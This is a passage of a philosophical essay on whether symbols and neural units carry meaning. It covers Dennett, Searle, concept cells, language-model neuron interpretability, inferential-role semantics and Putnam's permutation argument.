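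Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" made this difference smaller. One of its examples is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A group of five cells called the glider reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal. Anyone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along, without working out the steps in between. Yet the rules of the game don't mention gliders, and strictly speaking nothing in the game moves. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the facts that is shorter than a complete list, even if that description contains some errors. He thinks beliefs are real patterns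 of this kind in behaviour.

The glider strongly supports the claim about explanation, but it is not about anything. A pattern can therefore have a useful short description without having meaning, like the 35-user limit on Hofstadter's computer. Dennett answers that beliefs are the patterns an observer finds by assuming that a person is rational. He accepts the odd consequence that two observers could ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict her behaviour equally well, making different mistakes, and that no further fact would decide between them.

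### Smolensky's coffee and Stich's syntax

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended a view of the mind close to Hofstadter's. He studied networks of simple units, each with a level of activity that excites or inhibits others. In his view the units obey precise laws, but the things that people have words for correspond to patterns of activity over many units. He illustrated this with a deliberately simple representation of a cup of coffee, of which these are some of the units:

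| Unit | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it is found in a cup. Starting from a can of ground coffee would leave a pattern without the hot liquid or the porcelain. The network therefore has a family of overlapping patterns for coffee, and no single item stands for coffee in every context. A rule about coffee can describe the network's behaviour only roughly, because the exact laws are about the units.

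This explains how rules could operate on one kind of item while words correspond to another, but the units can still have meaning. In the example, each stands for something more specific than coffee, such as a burnt odour. Smolensky expected the units of a realistic network to be harder to name, but that difficulty would reflect the limits of our vocabulary and would not show that the units stand for nothing.

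In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich attacked the claim about explanation itself, proposing that psychology should do without content. An ordinary psychological law might be that people who believe that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, tend to conclude that *q*. Stich would replace it with a law about form, under which someone with inner states of the forms P and P → Q tends to acquire one of the form Q. Egan keeps content as a gloss on the theory of vision, but Stich saw no need for it in a finished theory of thought.

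Stich's reason was that we ascribe a belief by comparing someone's state with the one we would express in the same words. The comparison works for people who resemble us but fails for small children, people from very different cultures and patients with brain damage. Stich described Mrs T, an old woman who had lost much of her memory. She still said that President McKinley was assassinated, but could not say whether he was dead. It is unclear whether she believed that McKinley was assassinated, so it is also unclear whether a law about that belief applies to her. A law about forms can cover both her and a historian.

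Stich thus turned Pylyshyn's argument around by claiming that talk of content misses patterns. Both are partly right. Laws of form work well for steps of reasoning inside one head. They work poorly for the pedestrians who phone for help, because these people share a belief about the street in front of them but may not all have an inner state of the same form.

### Searle's wall

Newell, Pylyshyn and Stich all assume that a brain really has symbols with a certain form. Searle (2002) denied this in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, first presented in 1990. He had argued earlier that a program's syntax does not provide meaning, and he now added that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". On his view, a computer contains only voltages, which someone decides to count as 0s and 1s. One could build the same computer from water pipes, or from cats, mice and cheese, as long as someone could assign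 the digits. But then one can assign them to anything. According to Searle, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program.

A parity counter, a smaller program, shows how the assignment works. It tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. Suppose it receives 1, 0 and 1 while a wall passes through four arrangements of molecules.

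| Step | Input | State of the counter | Arrangement of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | even | A |
| 1 | 1 | odd | B |
| 2 | 0 | odd | C |
| 3 | 1 | even | D |

If we label A and D "even" and B and C "odd", the wall has gone through the same states as the counter. But if the first input had been 0, the counter would have stayed in the state "even". We chose the wall's labels after watching what it did, so they give us no reason to think that it would have moved to an arrangement labelled "even". In 1996 David Chalmers used this difference to answer arguments like Searle's. To run a program, a system must be organised so that it would have gone through the right states for other inputs too, and walls are not organised in this way.

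Searle had allowed that a stricter definition, perhaps one that mentions causal relations between states, could exclude the wall. He thought this missed the deeper problem that a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone's interpretation. Thompson (1997) observes in *Symbol Grounding* that this makes Searle's position the reverse of Dennett's. For Dennett, meaning is relative to a stance, and the brain's responses to syntax explain behaviour. Searle holds that conscious thoughts have meaning in themselves and that syntax is relative to an observer. He therefore thinks a person who consciously does long division follows its rules, whereas a calculator only behaves as if it did.

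Thompson replies with an example from biology. In a living cell, groups of three chemical units in DNA specify which amino acid the cell adds next to a protein. Four different triplets specify the amino acid alanine. The cell's machinery therefore treats four physically different triplets as the same, and it did so for billions of years before there were biologists to interpret it. Thompson concludes that syntax can be a high-level feature of physical interactions that scientists discover rather than assign. He thinks this also counts against the classical view of thought as pure symbol manipulation, because the syntax comes from the physical system and its dynamics.

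Searle is right that the labels depend on an observer, since nothing in the parity counter makes one of its states "even" rather than "odd" until someone says which state it started in. But the pattern of changes from state to state does not depend on the labels, and inferential theorists need only the pattern. If the pattern also depended on an observer, as Searle claims, then so would Block's conceptual roles and any meaning they determined.

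### Neurons that respond to one person

None of these arguments shows that small parts of the brain are meaningless, and recordings from patients make the claim look doubtful. Surgeons sometimes place thin wires deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and the wires can also record single cells. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published the best-known recordings in 2005. They recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight patients. They first showed each patient about 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which pictures made a cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things.

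They recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a few neighbouring cells that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but hardly at all for other faces or for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. A photograph and a printed name share no visual features, so this unit seems to respond to the person's identity rather than to how the image looks.

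The researchers did not conclude that one cell stands for one person. The patients saw fewer than a hundred pictures, which were very unlikely to include the only thing to which a cell responds. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such a cell responds to roughly half of one per cent of the things a person can recognise, or about 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises between 10,000 and 30,000. In later testing, the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in the series *Friends*. The disjunction problem arises here too, in a living brain, because the recordings cannot show whether the unit stands for Aniston and sometimes fires by mistake, or stands for something wider, such as the cast of *Friends*.

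Such cells also fire when a patient recalls something without seeing it. In a 2008 study by Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues, patients watched short film clips and later recalled them aloud. A cell that had responded most strongly to a clip from *The Simpsons* became active again just before the patient mentioned that clip. This makes it more plausible that the cells take part in thinking about something, and not only in the late stages of vision.

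### Units in artificial networks

Researchers can study artificial networks far more thoroughly, since they can record every unit and change any of them. A language model is a program trained to continue text. Each neuron in it calculates a number from the text so far, multiplies a fixed list of values by that number, and adds the result to a shared stream that later parts of the model use.

For several years most researchers thought that such neurons were poor units of meaning. The AI company Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks to separate the concepts.

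Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who had helped to produce some of the early evidence, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arose because a neuron's job expanded during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job, as Cammarata says, but the change from the earlier picture is large. In 2023, by one generous measure, researchers could interpret only 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons.

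In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the Gospel of John. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A theory based only on a symbol's causes would miss what unites the two uses.

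In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise describe a neuron by which neurons drive it and which use its output. A second model given short descriptions of this kind could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage or a random one. They also found that some neurons do combine several jobs.

A unit with one job still contributes only a small part of any prediction. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of one model's specialised neurons at each step, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each piece of text. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. This fits Smolensky's view that meaning is spread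 over patterns, except that the patterns' elements often have recognisable contents too.

### What an experiment could tell

These findings leave open whether a unit has its meaning by itself or only because of its place in the whole. One way to find out is to activate the unit artificially. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how the model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when researchers pushed each of its 442,368 neurons up and then down. In about 4 per cent of the replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron up produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." Single units can evidently have specific effects, but the library covers only one question, and no human has checked its labels.

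A better test is to keep the unit's output the same and change its surroundings. Shone and Dunlap did this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This counts against the idea that a unit's contribution depends on every detail of its position. However, all the layers learned together to use one shared stream, so the outputs never left the system where they had their effects.

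Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the effect of adding values to a model's internal activity can depend even more heavily on how the rest of the network responds. He trained a single list of values that made the model perform a different task when added at each of four strengths. He also found two lists that each produced one task when added alone, but produced an unrelated third task when added together. These lists were specially trained and are not natural neurons, so they do not refute the results about single units.

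The most telling experiment would swap the outputs of two neurons while leaving their inputs alone. Suppose one neuron is active for text about Colorado and the other for text about tornadoes. After the swap, text about Colorado would push the model towards writing about tornadoes. Fodor could say that the first neuron still means Colorado and that the model now draws bad conclusions from it. A role theorist could say that the neuron's meaning has changed. Both expect the same behaviour, so the experiment would not decide between them. It would refute only the view that a neuron alone determines what it contributes to the model.

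In an animal counterpart to this experiment, reported in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light reached only the rewired side of the brain, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. Cells that would have served hearing now served sight, so their location and type did not determine what their activity stood for.

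A unit can have a meaning even if that meaning depends on its connections. The word "rain" would mean nothing without the rest of English, yet it means something different from "snow". The claim that small parts have no meaning is therefore hard to maintain for the John neuron or the Halle Berry cell, on either a causal or an inferential theory. Hofstadter could accept this by saying that the cell may be one member of a large team that is active whenever the patient thinks of Halle Berry, in which case the team is the symbol and the cell is part of it. For artificial neurons, he could use his own example of "I" and "a", which are single letters and also words.

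## Which inferences fix a meaning

If a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with other symbols, an inferential theorist must decide which of those connections count. Suppose Ann thinks that brown cows are dangerous and Ben does not. Only Ann will infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a brown cow". If every inference counts towards a word's meaning, then "brown", "cow" and "dangerous" all mean something different to Ann and to Ben. If only some inferences count, the theorist has to explain what distinguishes them from the rest.

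### The slide into holism

Counting every inference leads to holism about meaning, the view that each symbol's meaning depends on its relations to all the others. The difference between Ann and Ben then spreads beyond three words, because if "dangerous" means something different to each of them, so does every word they connect with it, such as "bull" and "cliff". Fodor and Lepore think it follows that no two people share a belief and that nobody can contradict anyone else. When Ben says "brown cows are not dangerous", he does not deny what Ann asserted, because his words differ in meaning from hers. Ann cannot change her mind either, because the sentence she later rejects will not mean what it meant when she accepted it. Block adds that agreement becomes almost as puzzling as disagreement, because any two people differ in some beliefs about cows.

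Counting no inferences would give every word the same empty meaning. Counting only logical inferences is little better. *Brandom's Burdens* points out that logic treats "that's a cat" and "that's a mat" alike. The obvious candidates are analytic inferences, which are good solely because of what their words mean. The inference from "cow" to "animal" seems analytic, while the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous" does not. But in 1951 Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between analytic inferences and the rest.

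Even without a line between the inferences that fix a meaning and those that don't, it does not follow that every inference helps fix it. There is no sharp line between bald men and other men, yet some men are not bald. Fodor and Lepore admit that the usual argument for holism has this weakness, and they base their case against inferential theories on a different argument.

### Brown cows

In 1991 Fodor and Lepore argued that three popular claims cannot all be true:

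1. The meaning of an expression is its inferential role.
2. Meaning is compositional, so the meanings of the parts of a complex expression, and the way they are combined, fix the meaning of the whole.
3. There are no analytic inferences.

They regard the second claim as non-negotiable because it explains how people understand sentences they have never encountered, and why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

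The phrase "brown cow" illustrates the conflict. Ann infers "animal" from it because she infers "animal" from "cow", and she infers "not green" because she infers "not green" from "brown". She also infers "dangerous" from the phrase, but not from either word alone, because of what she believes about brown cows. Whole inferential roles are therefore not compositional, so if meanings are compositional, they are not whole inferential roles. A theorist could keep only the inferences that the phrase inherits from its parts. But an inference guaranteed by the meanings of the parts is analytic, and the third claim rules out analytic inferences.

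Fodor and Lepore think that Field's version, which defines roles by degrees of confidence, has the same problem. These figures for what Ann and Ben believe about their valley illustrate it:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cows that are dangerous | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Brown things that are dangerous | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Brown cows that are dangerous | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

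Ann and Ben have the same confidence that a given cow is dangerous, and the same confidence that a given brown thing is. But they differ completely in their confidence that a given brown cow is dangerous, so no formula could calculate that confidence from the other two.

If Fodor and Lepore are right, holists are wrong too. Either some inferences are analytic, and those could fix meanings without the others, or none are, and meaning is not inferential role.

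### Whether whole roles can be compositional

Block replies that Field's roles consist of conditional probabilities, not single figures. Ann gives "this cow is dangerous" a probability of 1 per cent, but given that the cow is brown, she gives it 90 per cent and Ben gives it 0 per cent. These conditional probabilities are therefore already part of the sentence's role for each of them. Block would similarly include "dangerous if brown" in the role of "cow". He calls the result hyper-compositional, because the meaning of each word carries information about all the others.

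This removes the inconsistency but makes compositionality trivial. Under Block's definition of a word's role, finding the role of "brown cows are dangerous" is like looking it up in a list, and nobody could work out the meaning of a new sentence from a list that already had to include it. Block accepts that his theory does not explain how people represent and combine meanings, and leaves that to psychology. This division of labour is reasonable, but it is a retreat from his 1986 paper, where he listed compositionality among the things a theory of meaning for psychology should explain.

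In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh offers a construction with finitely many rules. One rule for "brown" lets Ann replace it with "dangerous", but only where the sentence also describes the thing as a cow. She may therefore go from "Bertha is brown and is a cow" to "Bertha is dangerous and is a cow". Ann's brain stores only finitely many beliefs like the belief that brown cows are dangerous, so she needs only finitely many such rules.

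The rule looks contrived, but McCullagh answers that almost every inference has restrictions. For example, "John's suit is brown" implies "John's suit is coloured", but "nothing in Gerald's room is brown" does not imply "nothing in Gerald's room is coloured". He admits that one could just as well attach the rule to "cow", and compares this to choosing between two sets of axioms that yield the same theorems.

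McCullagh's construction meets Fodor and Lepore's demand better than Block's does, because a speaker could apply a finite set of rules to new sentences. But it is an odd account of meaning. If Ann learned that brown cows are gentle, she would change what she means by "brown" on one version and by "cow" on the other, and nothing would favour either version. McCullagh allows that inferential theorists may be replacing the ordinary notion of meaning instead of explaining it. He also notes that Ann would not need the rule if she had the words "if" and "and". She could believe that if something is brown and a cow, it is dangerous, and reason from that. This is surely closer to what people do, but it separates Ann's belief about the danger from her rules for "brown" and "cow", and holists deny that the two are separate.

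Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, concedes part of the argument. We can infer that an apple is red from its being a ripe Macintosh, but not from its being ripe or its being a Macintosh alone. Brandom thinks that languages are compositional only for inferences that depend on substituting one expression for another, and that for other inferences we may have to look at some apples to find out what follows from a new sentence. Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, reply that people look at apples to find out whether a sentence is true, and that they already know what it means. This seems right, because someone who has never seen a Macintosh can understand the sentence "ripe Macintoshes are red" and wonder whether it is true.

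### The dispute over analytic inferences

An inferential theorist could instead reject the third claim and hold that analytic inferences fix meanings. Fodor and Lepore object that this is circular, because analytic inferences are the ones that meanings guarantee. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, answers that no serious theorist would identify them that way. The theorist must find another property that these inferences share and describe it without mentioning meaning. Boghossian admits that nobody has come close to doing this and that inferential-role semantics has yet to be developed into a theory.

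He also argues that nobody who believes in meanings can accept the third claim. If words have definite meanings, two words can have the same one. Suppose someone uses "dog" and an invented word, "shmog", with exactly the same meaning. The inference from "this is a dog" to "this is a shmog" is then good because of meaning alone, whichever theory of meaning is correct. The "shmog" example comes from Fodor and Lepore's 1992 book, where they agree that Quine did not show that there are no analytic truths. They credit him with the weaker conclusion that we could not know such truths *a priori* (without evidence from experience). Boghossian replies that inferential theorists need not claim that anyone knows them *a priori*.

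The three claims are therefore inconsistent only if we read the third in a way that Fodor and Lepore reject. But this gives inferential theorists less than they need. The inference from "dog" to "shmog" is analytic because of what the words already mean, so it can't explain how they got those meanings. There are also too few analytic inferences to distinguish words from each other. Block compares "cats are animals" and "cats are grown-up kittens" with "dogs are animals" and "dogs are grown-up puppies". Apart from the nouns, the two pairs have the same pattern, so they do not distinguish "cat" from "dog". The inference from "dog" to "barks" would help, but hardly anyone thinks it is analytic.

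Even "cats are animals" may not be analytic. Putnam imagined discovering that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. Many people would then conclude that cats are not animals, rather than that cats had never existed.

The philosopher Georges Rey defends analyticity by separating four arguments in Quine's attack on it. Quine denied that conventions could make sentences true, and he held that people could give up any belief if the evidence required it. He also argued that evidence supports or undermines beliefs together, not one at a time, and that the notion of analyticity explains nothing. Rey thinks the real target of these arguments is the assumption that analytic truths are easy to recognise, which we have good reason to reject anyway. People follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and they might be equally unable to tell which inferences fix what they mean by "cat".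 Their reaction to the story about robots would then be poor evidence of which inferences do.

Positing hidden analytic inferences is a good answer to the argument that people can revise any belief, but a weaker answer to the charge that analyticity explains nothing. Linguists have reason to believe in hidden rules of grammar because those rules predict which sentences speakers accept. A defender of hidden analytic inferences needs a comparable prediction that we couldn't explain just as well by saying that people are very sure that cats are animals.

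Brandom describes an alternative from Sellars that does not rely on analyticity. Sellars counted an inference as part of a concept if it would still hold in counterfactual circumstances. If the coin in your pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083 °C, so the inference from being copper to melting at that temperature belongs to the concept of copper. If all the coins in your pocket happen to be copper, you can also infer that a coin is copper from its being in your pocket. But a nickel would not become copper if you put it there, so that inference does not belong to the concept. People draw this distinction in everyday reasoning, which meets Quine's demand for a difference that shows up in practice.

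Fodor and Lepore find the test too permissive. If a train was due at six and it is now past six, we can say that it would have arrived by now if it had been on time, but this is not part of anyone's concept of a train. Sellars could exclude such cases by counting only laws of nature, but then every discovery of a law would change a concept. Brandom accepts this consequence. Fodor and Lepore reply that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water learned something about water without changing the concept. The test excludes some inferences, but it still admits too many to explain how a child and a chemist can have the same concept of water.

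### Communication without identical roles

In *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, Whiting writes that defenders and critics of inferential-role semantics usually agree that only a distinction between analytic and other inferences could explain communication. Block and Brandom both try to do without that distinction.

Block uses his two factors to explain disagreement, much as Field used reference to explain how the student and the historian could disagree about Cicero. Ann's and Ben's thoughts differ in narrow content, but both are about cows, so Ann and Ben can disagree. Similarly, when an announcer reports that Bigbucks has won the Kentucky Derby, people who bet on the race can use the information without knowing how the announcer thinks of the horse.

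One might object that "brown cows are dangerous" becomes analytic for Ann, because the inference is part of what she means, while its denial becomes analytic for Ben. Block answers that narrow contents are neither true nor false by themselves, so they can't be true because of meaning. He borrows an example from Stephen White, in which water is very rare on Twin Earth and most of what people there call "liquid" consists of slippery grains. Their sentence "Water is a liquid" is false, although it has the same narrow content as our true one. Boghossian's answer is simpler. Perhaps Ann must *regard* an inference as good to mean what she does, but this doesn't make it good. His answer is preferable because it also works for theorists who reject narrow content.

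Block's solution explains disagreement, but only by taking truth conditions from a theory of reference, perhaps one like Fodor's. It also makes narrow content less useful for explaining behaviour, because if no two people share it, a law about how people with a certain narrow content behave would apply to only one person.

Harman and Block have therefore suggested replacing sameness of meaning with similarity. Ann and Ben make most of the same inferences with "cow", so the word means nearly the same to both. Fodor and Lepore object that this assumes what it should explain. We count Ann and Ben as making the same inference from "cow" to "gives milk" only if "milk" means the same to both, and a holist denies that it does. They also argue that similarity of meaning would make compositionality a matter of degree, so that "John loves Mary" would only "sort of" express the thought that John loves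 Mary. This second objection is weaker, because the meanings of Ann's own words can combine exactly even if they only resemble the meanings of Ben's.

Brandom answers the main objection by comparing patterns of inference among sounds, before assuming that the sounds share any meanings. His example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who believed that electrons orbit the nucleus of an atom. Suppose that Rutherford made these four moves, and that a physicist today makes all but the last:

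- from "lightning" to "electron"
- from "electron" to "charge"
- from "charge" to "magnetic field"
- from "electron" to "orbit"

If we pair each of Rutherford's words with the same word today, three of his four moves match. If we pair his "electron" with today's "charge" and his "charge" with today's "electron", none do. We can count the matches without knowing what any of the words mean.

Fodor and Lepore reply that sharing sounds doesn't help if Rutherford speaks Latin. But one could pair Latin words with English ones and count matches in the same way. They also object that Brandom relies on what people apply their words to, and that applying a word to something already involves meaning. This is a fair criticism of his full account, which includes responses to things as well as moves between words, but not of the bare comparison. The bare comparison has another weakness, which is that it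 treats all moves as equally important. Two people might agree on ninety trivial inferences and differ on the one that matters most. To give that inference more weight, we would have to know how much each inference contributes to meaning, which is the original problem in a milder form.

Brandom also holds that two people can communicate without having the same thing in their heads, just as Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers share a dance while performing different steps. On this view, when a hunter points at an animal you can see is a horse and says "that's a deer", you understand the hunter if you can work out that they will try to shoot a deer and are likely to shoot a horse. This plausibly describes a skill that people need in conversation, but it doesn't show that understanding consists only of that skill, since keeping track of the hunter's beliefs seems to require knowing what the hunter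 means by "deer".

Finally, Brandom distinguishes the norms that govern a concept from what people know about them. Two people who call a coin "copper" both commit themselves to its melting at 1,084 °C, even if neither has heard of that figure. They can therefore share the concept despite making different inferences. *Brandom's Burdens* had already objected that if you accept the inference from "dog" to "animal" and someone else rejects it, the two of you follow different norms, so we still have to ask which norms fix the meaning. Brandom can reply that the norms depend on what really follows from something's being copper, not on what anyone accepts. But this assumes that both speakers are talking about copper rather than, say, any reddish metal, without explaining what makes that so.

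### Speakers who reject the obvious

Even if theorists could identify the inferences that fix a meaning, competent speakers might refuse to make them. Williamson, who raised a similar objection to Dummett's account of slurs, describes two speakers who do not accept "every vixen is a vixen". Peter considers the sentence false because he thinks that "every vixen" implies that there is at least one vixen, and he believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist. Stephen does not accept it as true because he thinks that some ancestors of modern foxes were borderline cases of vixens, and his theory of vague words says that sentences about borderline cases lack a truth value. Both men speak fluent English, and their neighbours have no trouble talking to them about animals. Their mistakes seem to concern logic and zoology, not the meanings of "every" and "vixen".

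One real case is that of Vann McGee, a distinguished logician who argued in 1985 against the rule that lets us infer *B* from *A* and "if *A* then *B*". His example was the American presidential election of 1980, in which the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since Carter was much more likely to. McGee may be wrong about the rule, but he clearly understands "if".

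These cases refute the view that understanding a word requires making some particular inference with it. They also count against Boghossian's suggestion that speakers must at least regard the inferences that fix a meaning as valid, because Peter, Stephen and McGee have considered the inferences and rejected them. An inferential theorist could say that Peter is still disposed to accept the sentence but that his theories prevent him from doing so. Williamson replies that Peter's habits of thought may have changed to fit his theories, and that he could still understand the words.

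A looser requirement does better. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* notes that the "strict" link between understanding and assent, which Williamson attacks, is only one way of connecting them. Perhaps a speaker must make enough of the usual inferences, with no single one being necessary. Peter still infers "female" and "fox" from "vixen", and McGee accepts the usual rule for "if" in simple cases. This requirement fits all three men, but "enough" is as hard to measure as similarity of meaning.

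Brandom's theory is safer because it concerns the inferences people ought to make, not the ones they do make. On this theory, Peter can mean what everyone else means by "every" and still be wrong about what follows. But the theory must then explain why the usual norms apply to Peter rather than norms of his own. The natural answer is that he belongs to a community of English speakers and intends to speak as they do. Williamson also thinks people share meanings because they take part in a common practice, not because they all accept certain sentences. If so, a word's ordinary meaning cannot be found in one person's inferences alone.

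### The price of each version

On the selective version, a few special inferences fix each word's meaning. This works best for logical words such as "and", though McGee's case shows that people can understand even a logical word without accepting its inference rule. The selective version remains possible for words like "cow", but nobody has found a way to identify which inferences fix the meaning.

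Holism also remains viable in Block's version, which uses reference to explain how people can disagree. But that version needs both a theory of reference and a separate account of how people understand new sentences. Brandom's version can accommodate mistakes and unusual speakers, but speakers may have to investigate the world to discover what their own words commit them to.

Fodor and Lepore's alternative, on which only connections with the world fix meaning, implies that words have no relations of meaning to one another, only to things. Fodor and Lepore admit that many linguists would have good reason to resist this, because those who study relations of meaning between words would have nothing to study. The view also makes it hard to explain why someone who sincerely said "this is a cow, but it isn't an animal" would seem to have misunderstood a word.

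## Whether relations among symbols can settle what they refer to

A theorist who could list exactly the inferences that fix the meaning of "cow" would still have to explain why a word with those inferences refers to cows. The rules of the pq-system, which are very simple, allow two equally good readings. An objection that Bertrand Russell faced in 1928 suggests that even a much larger network of rules would do little to rule out alternative readings.

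### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can infer only the structure of the world beyond our experience. For example, we can infer that the causes of the notes we hear form a series that corresponds to pitch, but not what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would amount to very little.

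Two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic. In Newman's example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

Suppose four people form a ring, in which each knows two of the others. We can define a relation that holds between a kettle and a spoon, the spoon and a cat, the cat and the moon, and the moon and the kettle, but between no other pairs. Under this relation, these four things also form a ring. We could do the same with any four things, so from the claim that *some* relation arranges the world in a ring, we learn only that the world contains four things. In general, a collection has every structure possible for its number of members, under one relation or another.

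The relation between the kettle and the others is just a list of pairs, and Russell might have insisted on a real relation. Newman thought this would hardly help. Suppose we name four objects *a*, α, β and γ, and want a relation that links the first to each of the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is more than a list. Russell could have asked for an *important* relation instead, but he claimed to know nothing about relations in the outside world except which things they hold between, so he couldn't compare their importance.

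Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as closeness in space and time. Learning that events form a certain pattern under that relation would then be informative. Russell conceded the point in a letter. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell's original view, arguing that the triviality charge does not show that purely structural claims are uninformative. Knowing how many things there are is informative, but it is far less than Russell expected from physics.

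The view that symbols refer to whatever has a matching structure faces the same difficulty. Hofstadter's symbols for thunder and rain may trigger each other in a pattern that matches the weather. But unless something determines which relations in the world the pattern has to match, it also matches any other collection of the right size.

### Putnam's permutations

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam developed a similar argument about whole languages. It starts from the correct interpretation of a language and constructs others by shuffling what the words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates this with three sprinters, the Jamaicans Usain Bolt and Asafa Powell and the American Justin Gatlin. We can add a relation by comparing their best times over 100 metres, where Bolt is fastest, followed by Powell and then Gatlin. The shuffle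 replaces Bolt with Gatlin, Powell with Bolt, and Gatlin with Powell.

| Expression | Usual reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt, Powell | Gatlin, Bolt |
| "is faster than" | Bolt–Powell, Bolt–Gatlin, Powell–Gatlin | Gatlin–Bolt, Gatlin–Powell, Bolt–Powell |

On the shuffled reading, "Bolt is Jamaican" is still true, because "Bolt" refers to Gatlin and "is Jamaican" applies to Gatlin. "Gatlin is Jamaican" is still false, because "Gatlin" refers to Powell and "is Jamaican" no longer applies to him. "Powell is faster than Gatlin" is now about Bolt and Powell, in that order, and that pair is on the list.

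Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. Let π(*x*) be the person who replaces *x*. If a name refers to *x* and a predicate applies to the members of a set *S* on the usual reading, then the sentence combining them is true on the shuffled reading exactly when π(*x*) is among the replacements for the members of *S*. Since no two people have the same replacement, this happens exactly when *x* is in *S*. Words like "not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, and "everyone" covers the same three people on both readings. An inference that never leads from truth to falsehood on the usual reading therefore never does so on the shuffled one. So even if someone followed every rule of the language perfectly, the rules would fit both readings.

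The sentences about nationality can even be interpreted as being about numbers. They all keep their truth values if "Bolt" refers to 3, "Gatlin" to 4 and "Powell" to 5, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers. Button (2013) explains in *The Limits of Realism* that, by a standard theorem of logic, any consistent theory in an ordinary formal language is true under some interpretation in which it is only about whole numbers.

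One might reply that meaning also determines when a sentence *would* be true if the facts were different. Putnam answered in 1981 with a reading of "A cat is on a mat" that varies with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | "cat" refers to | "mat" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
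| No cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks |

The sentence is true in the first two cases and false in the last, since no quark is on a quark. It is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as usual, even though "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world. Vann McGee objected that a name like "Bolt" has to refer to the same person in every possible situation. Button agrees that this requirement would exclude many shuffled readings. We could meet the requirement by using the same shuffle in every situation, unless different people exist in different situations.

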